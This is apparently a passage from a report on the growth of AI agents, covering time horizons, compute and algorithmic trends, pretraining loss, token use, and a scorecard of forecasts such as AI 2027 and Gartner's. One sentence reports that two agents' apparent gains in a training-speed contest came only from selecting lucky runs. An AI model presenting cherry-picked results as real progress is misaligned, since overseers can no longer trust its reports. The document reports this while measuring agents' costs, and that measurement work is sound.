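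*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) separately tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI, with similar results. None of the models met the standard that the institute expects of an employee.

The company data are the better guide to what an agent can take over today, but they are less suited to measuring growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply, but staff tend to give harder work to better agents. If a researcher used to delegate only routine half-hour jobs and now also delegates difficult ones, the success rate for half-hour tasks could stay the same even if the agents had improved a great deal. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

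### Whether use followed capability

If longer horizons lead people to use agents more, use should rise after better models appear, as it did in software and research. The jump in adoption among established GitHub projects and Contaldi's second break in arXiv submissions both came around the start of 2026, soon after the release of more capable models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in June and July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart discussed by Willison (2026). His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

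Ordinary businesses responded much less. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of smaller organisations that were scaling agents barely changed between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the leading horizon grew from about two hours to 12 or more. A company may need a year to change how it handles invoices, while a programmer can switch to a new model in an afternoon. The supply of tools does not follow the horizon closely either, since developers began publishing MCP servers in late 2024, before most of the growth in capability.

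Even where the timing fits, other causes are possible. Anthropic released Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rise in adoption that followed could be due to the better model, the new product or the publicity for both. Like revenue, spending is ambiguous evidence, because it also rises when a new model costs more or uses more tokens for the same work. Longer data series would not establish the cause, because any two quantities that grow exponentially are almost perfectly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Adoption could also drive capability, if revenue from users pays for the next model.

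Random assignment can separate these explanations. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, enthusiasm for new models cannot explain the difference.

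The pilot covered only one task. It measured speed, not adoption, because the participants could not choose their model. An experiment on adoption would give a random half of a product's customers the new model a month early, at the same price, with the same features and no announcement. If those customers then delegated more work than the rest, the better model would be the cause.

Existing records could provide weaker evidence without an experiment. If capability drives use, people should delegate more of the kinds of work at which a new model has improved most, whereas publicity should increase delegation of all kinds of work. OpenAI already breaks down agents' success by kind of work. If it also published the number of tasks in each category before and after a new model's release, outsiders could make the comparison.

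## Computing power for training and running agents

Each year, developers use several times more computing power, or compute, to train their largest language models, and running agents takes additional compute. This increase partly explains why agents can complete longer tasks. Developers have also learned to get the same performance from less compute. At OpenAI, most of the gains between 2023 and 2025 came with little improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

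### Four ways to lengthen a task

An agent on a long task has to get many steps right in a row, or notice and repair the ones it gets wrong. If each step carries a 1% risk of a mistake the agent can't repair, it has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. At a risk of 0.5% it gets through 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. Developers can improve the odds in four ways:

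- **Pretraining compute** lets a developer train a larger model, or train it on more text. The model then knows more, such as how a piece of software works, and makes fewer mistakes per step.
- **Compute for reinforcement learning** lets the model attempt more tasks and receive a reward for each success. It can pick up habits that matter on long tasks, like testing code before moving on.
- **Inference compute**, the computation used each time a trained model runs, pays for longer reasoning before each action, more steps or several attempts.
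- **Algorithmic progress** gives the same capability for less compute. The developer can spend the savings on any of the other three.

These inputs depend on one another. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, that later training lets it access that knowledge, and that the harness lets it apply it. For example, if a model knew little about software, reinforcement learning on software tasks would mostly reward lucky guesses.

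### How fast compute and efficiency have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

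Growth in "effective compute" is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency, so fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency make a 30-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 6), or 47% of that growth. If efficiency only doubles each year, compute contributes 70%.

That split is less exact than it looks. Such an estimate can credit algorithms with anything that raises scores without raising training compute, including longer reasoning at inference. Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. Nobody could say how much of the fourfold gain to credit to the method and how much to the larger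 run.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply points out that it covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Kaplan also thinks public estimates of Claude's training compute are typically too high. If estimates for other companies are too high as well, Epoch AI's trend may need revising.

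Kaplan's figure covers the training of released models, which is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs roughly $2 an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The part not spent on training released models pays for serving customers and for research, including the experiments that produce algorithmic progress. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so even if better algorithms account for most of the gains, compute can still limit how fast researchers find them.

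Research compute is also central to a dispute over AI's own contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, and uses this model:

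software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour while compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling the speed requires doubling both labour and compute. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

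Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for all N tokens in a text gives the loss:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. e^(−L) is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a lower loss means the model typically gave the correct token a higher probability.

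*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
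| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

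Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should instead produce a curve that flattens, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If the avoidable loss starts at 0.4 and each tenfold increase removes a tenth of what remains, the first three increases lower the loss by 0.040, 0.036 and 0.032.

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The numbers are compatible with this. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model at 0.76. If that model dates from autumn 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, little more than a quarter of the recent rate. If gw is right, the sevenfold ratio compares a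 stall with a recovery, and the line should flatten once OpenAI has applied the accumulated research, whereas it should stay steep if algorithmic progress has sped up permanently.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that the record may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If a program takes 1,000 tokens under the old scheme at a loss of 0.91 each, the total is 910. If the new scheme needs only 900 tokens, an equally good model would score 1.01 per token and look worse. Without a correction, this change would have hidden progress before 2026 and exaggerated the contrast afterwards. OpenAI also concedes that its sample is small. Because the sample is code, adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without improving the model at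 anything else.

Even complete data on loss would leave out much of what makes agents capable. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over most of that period, METR's time horizon for the company's models rose from minutes to hours. Radar Digital reports two similar comparisons from Kaplan, who uses an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

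Loss stayed flat in those years partly because developers can use better pretraining methods to reduce the compute a model needs instead of improving the model. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks. A model that needs less compute leaves more for reinforcement learning and long runs, and the loss doesn't measure the gains from either.

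### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

In early 2026, some observers explained the recent speed-up in time horizons by a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. Developers had started by spending very little on it, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. This could last only until reinforcement learning took up a large share of the budget. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

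| | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| Year 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50-fold |
| Year 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25-fold |
| Year 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5-fold |

Total compute grows fivefold every year. Once reinforcement learning's share of the total stops rising, the compute used for it can grow no faster than that. Supporters of this explanation expected the doubling time of the time horizon to return from about three and a half months to the earlier seven in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster rate would add about 3.4 extra doublings, so the time horizon would remain about 11 times as long as it would have been without the speedup.

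The explanation fits the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested each curve on later results held out from the fit. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best description was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that setting.

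That study cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of inference compute, because developers expanded both within the same few months. The three measures that showed acceleration are also weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may have been smaller in work without checkable answers.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's data so far. If the doubling time had returned to seven months right after Claude Opus 4.5, the leading time horizon would have reached about 13 hours nine months later. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released at about that time, is a working week, roughly three times as long. The estimates for the two models rest on different tasks, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the earlier suite as nearly saturated by the start of the year, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

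This does not prove that reinforcement learning kept producing gains. Its contribution could have faded in 2026 just as faster pretraining made up for it, and the time horizon would show only the combined effect. In a comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another reason for the delay. The frontier may have kept its pace because Anthropic got the same boost as OpenAI a year later and overtook it. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and neither company sped up a second time.

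If so, the boost could still run out in 2027, once all the major developers have completed their expansions. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests instead that AI is doing more of the research, in which case growth could continue or speed up. It would help distinguish between the two explanations if developers published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning on each model.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

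Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the time horizon directly to compute. They conclude that the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. A simplified version of the derivation starts from a horizon H that depends on training compute C and on the efficiency of algorithms A:

H = (A × C)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly effective compute affects the horizon. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates g add up:

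g_H = α × (g_A + g_C)

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. If improvements also get harder to find, algorithms can keep growing at a steady rate only while compute does. Writing this as g_A = s × g_C, where s is the strength of the spillover, gives

g_H = α × (1 + s) × g_C

The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues need only the ratio of the two growth rates, not the separate values of α and s. With Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months for compute and METR's original seven months for the horizon, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is 0.74.

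Compute growth could slow for at least two reasons. Epoch AI estimates that developers have been making their training runs 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, a limit they would reach around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once they hold most of them, as Epoch AI points out, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Applying the ratio of 0.74 to each case gives:

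| Growth in training compute | Compute doubles every | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, the current trend | 5.2 months | 7 months |
| 3.6-fold, if runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold, if growth only matches chip production | 9 months | 12 months |

Small differences in growth rate add up to long delays. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute and found that agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

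The 2026 results fit the model poorly. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio must be 1.4, almost twice its old value, unless compute growth nearly doubled as well. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress sped up roughly twofold while growth in its training compute did not. A one-time boost from reinforcement learning would explain this without refuting the model, because the ratio would later fall back. Research compute may also have grown faster than training compute.

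The model assumes that AI cannot speed up algorithmic progress indefinitely with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson considers such a speed-up possible but far from inevitable, and expects that a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress at several times today's pace. The seven-year delay therefore depends on the assumption that compute limits research.

### Buying longer tasks with inference compute

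A developer can also enable an agent to complete longer tasks without further training by paying for more reasoning and more attempts. In a July note on agents' spending, METR (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend. This omission matters little if the agent gets stuck early, but a lot if it is still making progress when its cost approaches a person's wages.

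The note proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the money below that budget and less above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six agents budgets that ran to more than $10,000, starting them from a version that trained in about 86 seconds.

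The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, which showed that they had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements before their returns diminished. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most cases, so a cheaper language model would have reduced the total only slightly. Inference compute helped the newer agents, but spending more did not let them keep up with people.

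Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending mostly does not explain the growth in METR's time horizon. A comment on the post proposes testing this by comparing how fast inference costs and the horizon double. Suppose an agent spends $10 on a task that takes a person two hours. If a newer agent spends $20 on a four-hour task, it still costs $5 per hour of human work, and the trend can continue. If it spends $60, the cost per hour has tripled, and if that cost kept rising, growth would end when the agent cost more than the person.

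### Tokens as a measure of use

Compute can also serve as a proxy for use, usually measured as the number of tokens models process. Anthropic's engineers reported in June 2025 that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Agents now run for longer, so these ratios have probably grown.

The agent loop explains why. At each step the harness sends the model the whole history again. If the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds d more, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

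T = n × P + d × n × (n − 1) / 2

With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 added per step, the total rises much faster than the number of steps:

| Steps | Tokens read | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| 50 | 1,475,000 | 29,500 |
| 100 | 5,450,000 | 54,500 |

Doubling an agent's steps from 50 to 100 multiplies the tokens by 3.7. Harnesses limit this growth by condensing the history, and providers save computation by reusing stored results for the unchanged part of the prompt. A token count that includes this part every time it is repeated therefore overstates both the computation used and the work done.

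Total token use is the number of attempts multiplied by the average number of tokens per attempt, and only some attempts succeed. Suppose a company's token use rises 12-fold in a year while the average number of tokens per attempt quadruples. The number of attempts then only triples. If the success rate also falls from 80% to 60% because staff delegate harder work, the number of completed tasks rises by a factor of 2.25.

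New tasks may be worth more than the old ones, so a plain count of completed tasks could understate the growth in useful work. Weighting each completed task by the time a person would need to do it would correct for that. Total token use can also mislead, because it would fall if a more efficient model finished the same job in half the steps, even though the agent did as much work as before.

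## Forecasts of agent growth and how they fared

Since 2025, forecasters have underestimated the growth of agents more often than they have overestimated it. Their forecasts were too low for task length, mathematics and revenue, but too high for one well-known coding test and for how much the public would worry about AI. Some of the most quoted forecasts, about products and projects, can't be scored because their terms are undefined.

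### Gartner's forecasts for products and projects

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The share would have to double at least three times in 16 months, or about once every five months. The deadline is weeks away, but the announcement does not define an enterprise application or explain how to count one.

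Whether the forecast proves correct could depend on how applications are counted. Suppose businesses can choose from 1,000 applications, 100 from large suppliers and 900 from small ones. Ninety of the large suppliers' applications include an agent, as do 160 of the small suppliers'. That is 25% of all applications, so the forecast is wrong. But if the large suppliers have 80% of the users, the share weighted by users is about 76%, and the forecast is easily met.

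Gartner's wording is more ambiguous, because the same announcement also gives the figure as "up to 40%", which a result of 10% would satisfy. Two months earlier, Gartner had forecast that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. If both forecasts were right, the share would reach 40% in 2026 and then fall to 33% by 2028. Gartner may have become more optimistic between the two forecasts, or it may distinguish task-specific agents from "agentic AI", but it did not explain the difference in either announcement.

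Gartner also edited the August announcement on 5 September. In the earlier text, reprinted by IT-Online, Gartner forecast that "almost every" enterprise application would have an AI assistant by the end of 2025, but it later changed this to "most". In another early copy, Gartner (2025) forecast that agentic AI would drive about 30% of revenue from enterprise applications. The edited version presents this share, worth over $450 billion in 2035, as a best case, so a lower result would no longer contradict the forecast.

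Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027 has another year to run. It has a similar problem, because Gartner did not specify which projects to include. Suppose companies start 100 projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and by the deadline have cancelled 60%, 40% and 10% of them, respectively. They would have cancelled 60% of the projects started in 2025, the year of the forecast, but only 26% of all projects. When the number of projects grows quickly, many of them are recent and have had little time to fail, which lowers the overall cancellation rate.

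The meaning of "cancelled" is also unclear, since a company might end a pilot as planned or merge two projects into one. Gartner's announcement cites a poll in which 3,412 webinar attendees reported how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had dropped.

### Forecasts of task length

Capability forecasts are easier to score because METR has repeatedly measured the same quantity, the time horizon. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their seven-month doubling time and expected that within five years agents would complete many software tasks that take a person a month. At that rate, the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would have grown to about six hours by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released around then, has a horizon of about a working week, nearly seven times as long.

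METR's uncertainty interval would not have covered the error. The shortest doubling time in its January 2026 interval for models since 2019 was 162 days, which gives a forecast of only about ten hours. Such an interval reflects how precisely METR knew the average past rate and does not allow for the rate changing, as it did. If the latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, agents will reach month-long tasks in spring 2027, about three years before the deadline.

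By the start of 2026, recent growth looked faster, but forecasters did not know whether it would last. In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time gave just under 20 hours and a four-month doubling time about 50, so her median was close to the slower trend. In March, after one new model, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached the top of her January range about four months before the end of the year.

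In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes the same habit in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to limit the error when the two trends are equally likely, but the forecast will be wrong if either one continues.

Forecasts of faster growth could also be wrong. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR then measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

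### AI 2027 and its pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from 2025 until a fictional company, OpenBrain, automated its own research in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ because a year can be more likely than any other even if the event will probably happen after it.

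The scenario gives many numbers for specific dates. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked those for 2025, and Todd compared a revenue figure for September 2026. A commenter on tdo's post read the time horizon in the last row off the scenario's graph.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test on real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
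| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 3 hours, reached in April 2026 |

The last row is hard to score because the published graph contained an error. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model that was supposed to produce the graph. The reader in tdo's discussion had reasonably treated GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon at 80% reliability as strong evidence against the curve. The curve was too high, but progress over the next eight months was much faster than the reader expected.

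Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each result into a pace of progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reached $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, so by a rough calculation its value grew at a third of the predicted pace. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

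The average depends on how the predictions are weighted. The LessWrong edition of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category because they cared more about what models could do than about computing power. That choice is sensible, but others could defend the higher figures.

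AI 2027 also did fairly well on how people would use agents. It predicted that in 2025 personal assistants would struggle to become widely used while coding agents changed programming, and both happened. It was less accurate in predicting that programmers would give agents much of their work through Slack or Teams. It also predicted that the leading developer would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies was at most about two months.

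The pace so far can also be used to adjust the scenario's later dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen from early 2027 to spring 2028. Both ranges assume that the pace so far will hold for steps nobody has yet observed, such as AI taking over research.

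### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, regularly updates its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss its human software engineers. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that it had moved to mid-2028 by April. By August, it was November 2027.

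Only part of the April change came from a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, but he also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group came to regard not knowing the required time horizon as a serious weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

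In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. However, today's uplift is poorly known. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by a year, to May 2029.

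In the August update, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were June 2027 and October 2070, while Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030. They agreed far more about the earliest plausible date than about the latest.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

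They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations for the Superhuman AI Researcher gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several used data from the same company. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

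Such a surprise could mean that either the old model or the new estimate is wrong. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceleration had a 4% chance of being real before the report, and that a report like METR's would appear in 80% of cases where it was real and 10% of cases where it wasn't. In 1,000 cases, the 40 real accelerations would produce 32 reports and the other 960 cases would produce 96. Only 32 of the 128 reports would reflect a real acceleration, so the report would raise the chance that it was real from 4% to 25%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, but keeping only the simulations that match an estimate assumes the estimate is true.

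Tadepalli (2026) raises a separate objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Even if AI automates AI research, it may not quickly surpass experts in every other field, because progress there may depend on data that researchers still have to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so someone who already expected a long delay between that and AI surpassing experts in every other field has little reason to change their mind.

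None of these forecasts can be scored before the end of 2027, and some may be hard to score even then, because a company is unlikely to announce that it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if developers do slow down, people will disagree over whether the forecasts were wrong or the assumption wasn't met.

### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

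In November 2026, Naam argued that forecasts based on METR's chart, and AI 2027 in particular, describe agents far more capable than those that OpenAI and Google use. He compared task lengths at 80% reliability:

| Compared with the companies' own data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
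| Estimate for the most capable models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The bottom row compares an estimated 26.7 hours with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam took the 26.7 hours from an estimate converted from Epoch AI's general capability index, not from a METR measurement, and the conversion may be too generous. Todd reports an 80% horizon of three hours by April, which would have grown to about seven hours by September at a 3.6-month doubling time. That would be about 36 times OpenAI's figure, close to the 33 times in the first row. The first row is the fairer comparison because it matches the models.

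A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work matters more for deciding what to delegate than for forecasting growth. If performance on real work lags benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current rate. A factor of 133 would mean a delay of about 25 months. Forecasters who ignored the gap would expect a given level of performance on real work about a year and a half to two years too early. That is a serious error for a scenario set in 2027, but progress would still be fast.

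The argument therefore depends on whether agents are improving at the same rate on real work. Naam believes they aren't, but the slow growth he found at OpenAI between June and October may be partly because staff give better agents harder work. OpenAI could settle much of this by saving a few hundred real tasks with their original files, running each new model on them and having staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

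Naam's data are also weaker evidence against METR's extrapolation than against AI 2027. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated success on well-defined software tasks, and their forecast was too low. Using the time horizon to predict when AI will automate research requires the further assumption that success on such tasks carries over to messier work. Naam's comparison casts doubt on that assumption.

### Surveys and tournaments

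Individual forecasts are easy to cherry-pick, so a survey that closes in advance and resolves every question on the same date gives a better test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers one such survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
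| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

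The median forecaster did well on benchmarks, but was clearly too low on one and missed others by smaller amounts in both directions. Late information helped somewhat, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and later respondents could raise their answers. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had beaten the earlier median forecast for FrontierMath a year early.

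The median forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual result, while the median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure instead of the correct one for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

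The organisers recruited these respondents mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI, so they were not a representative sample of forecasters. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Because the group expected such rapid progress, its underestimate of revenue is stronger evidence than the same error by sceptics would be.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to conclude much about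 skill, but the forecasts again underestimated change.

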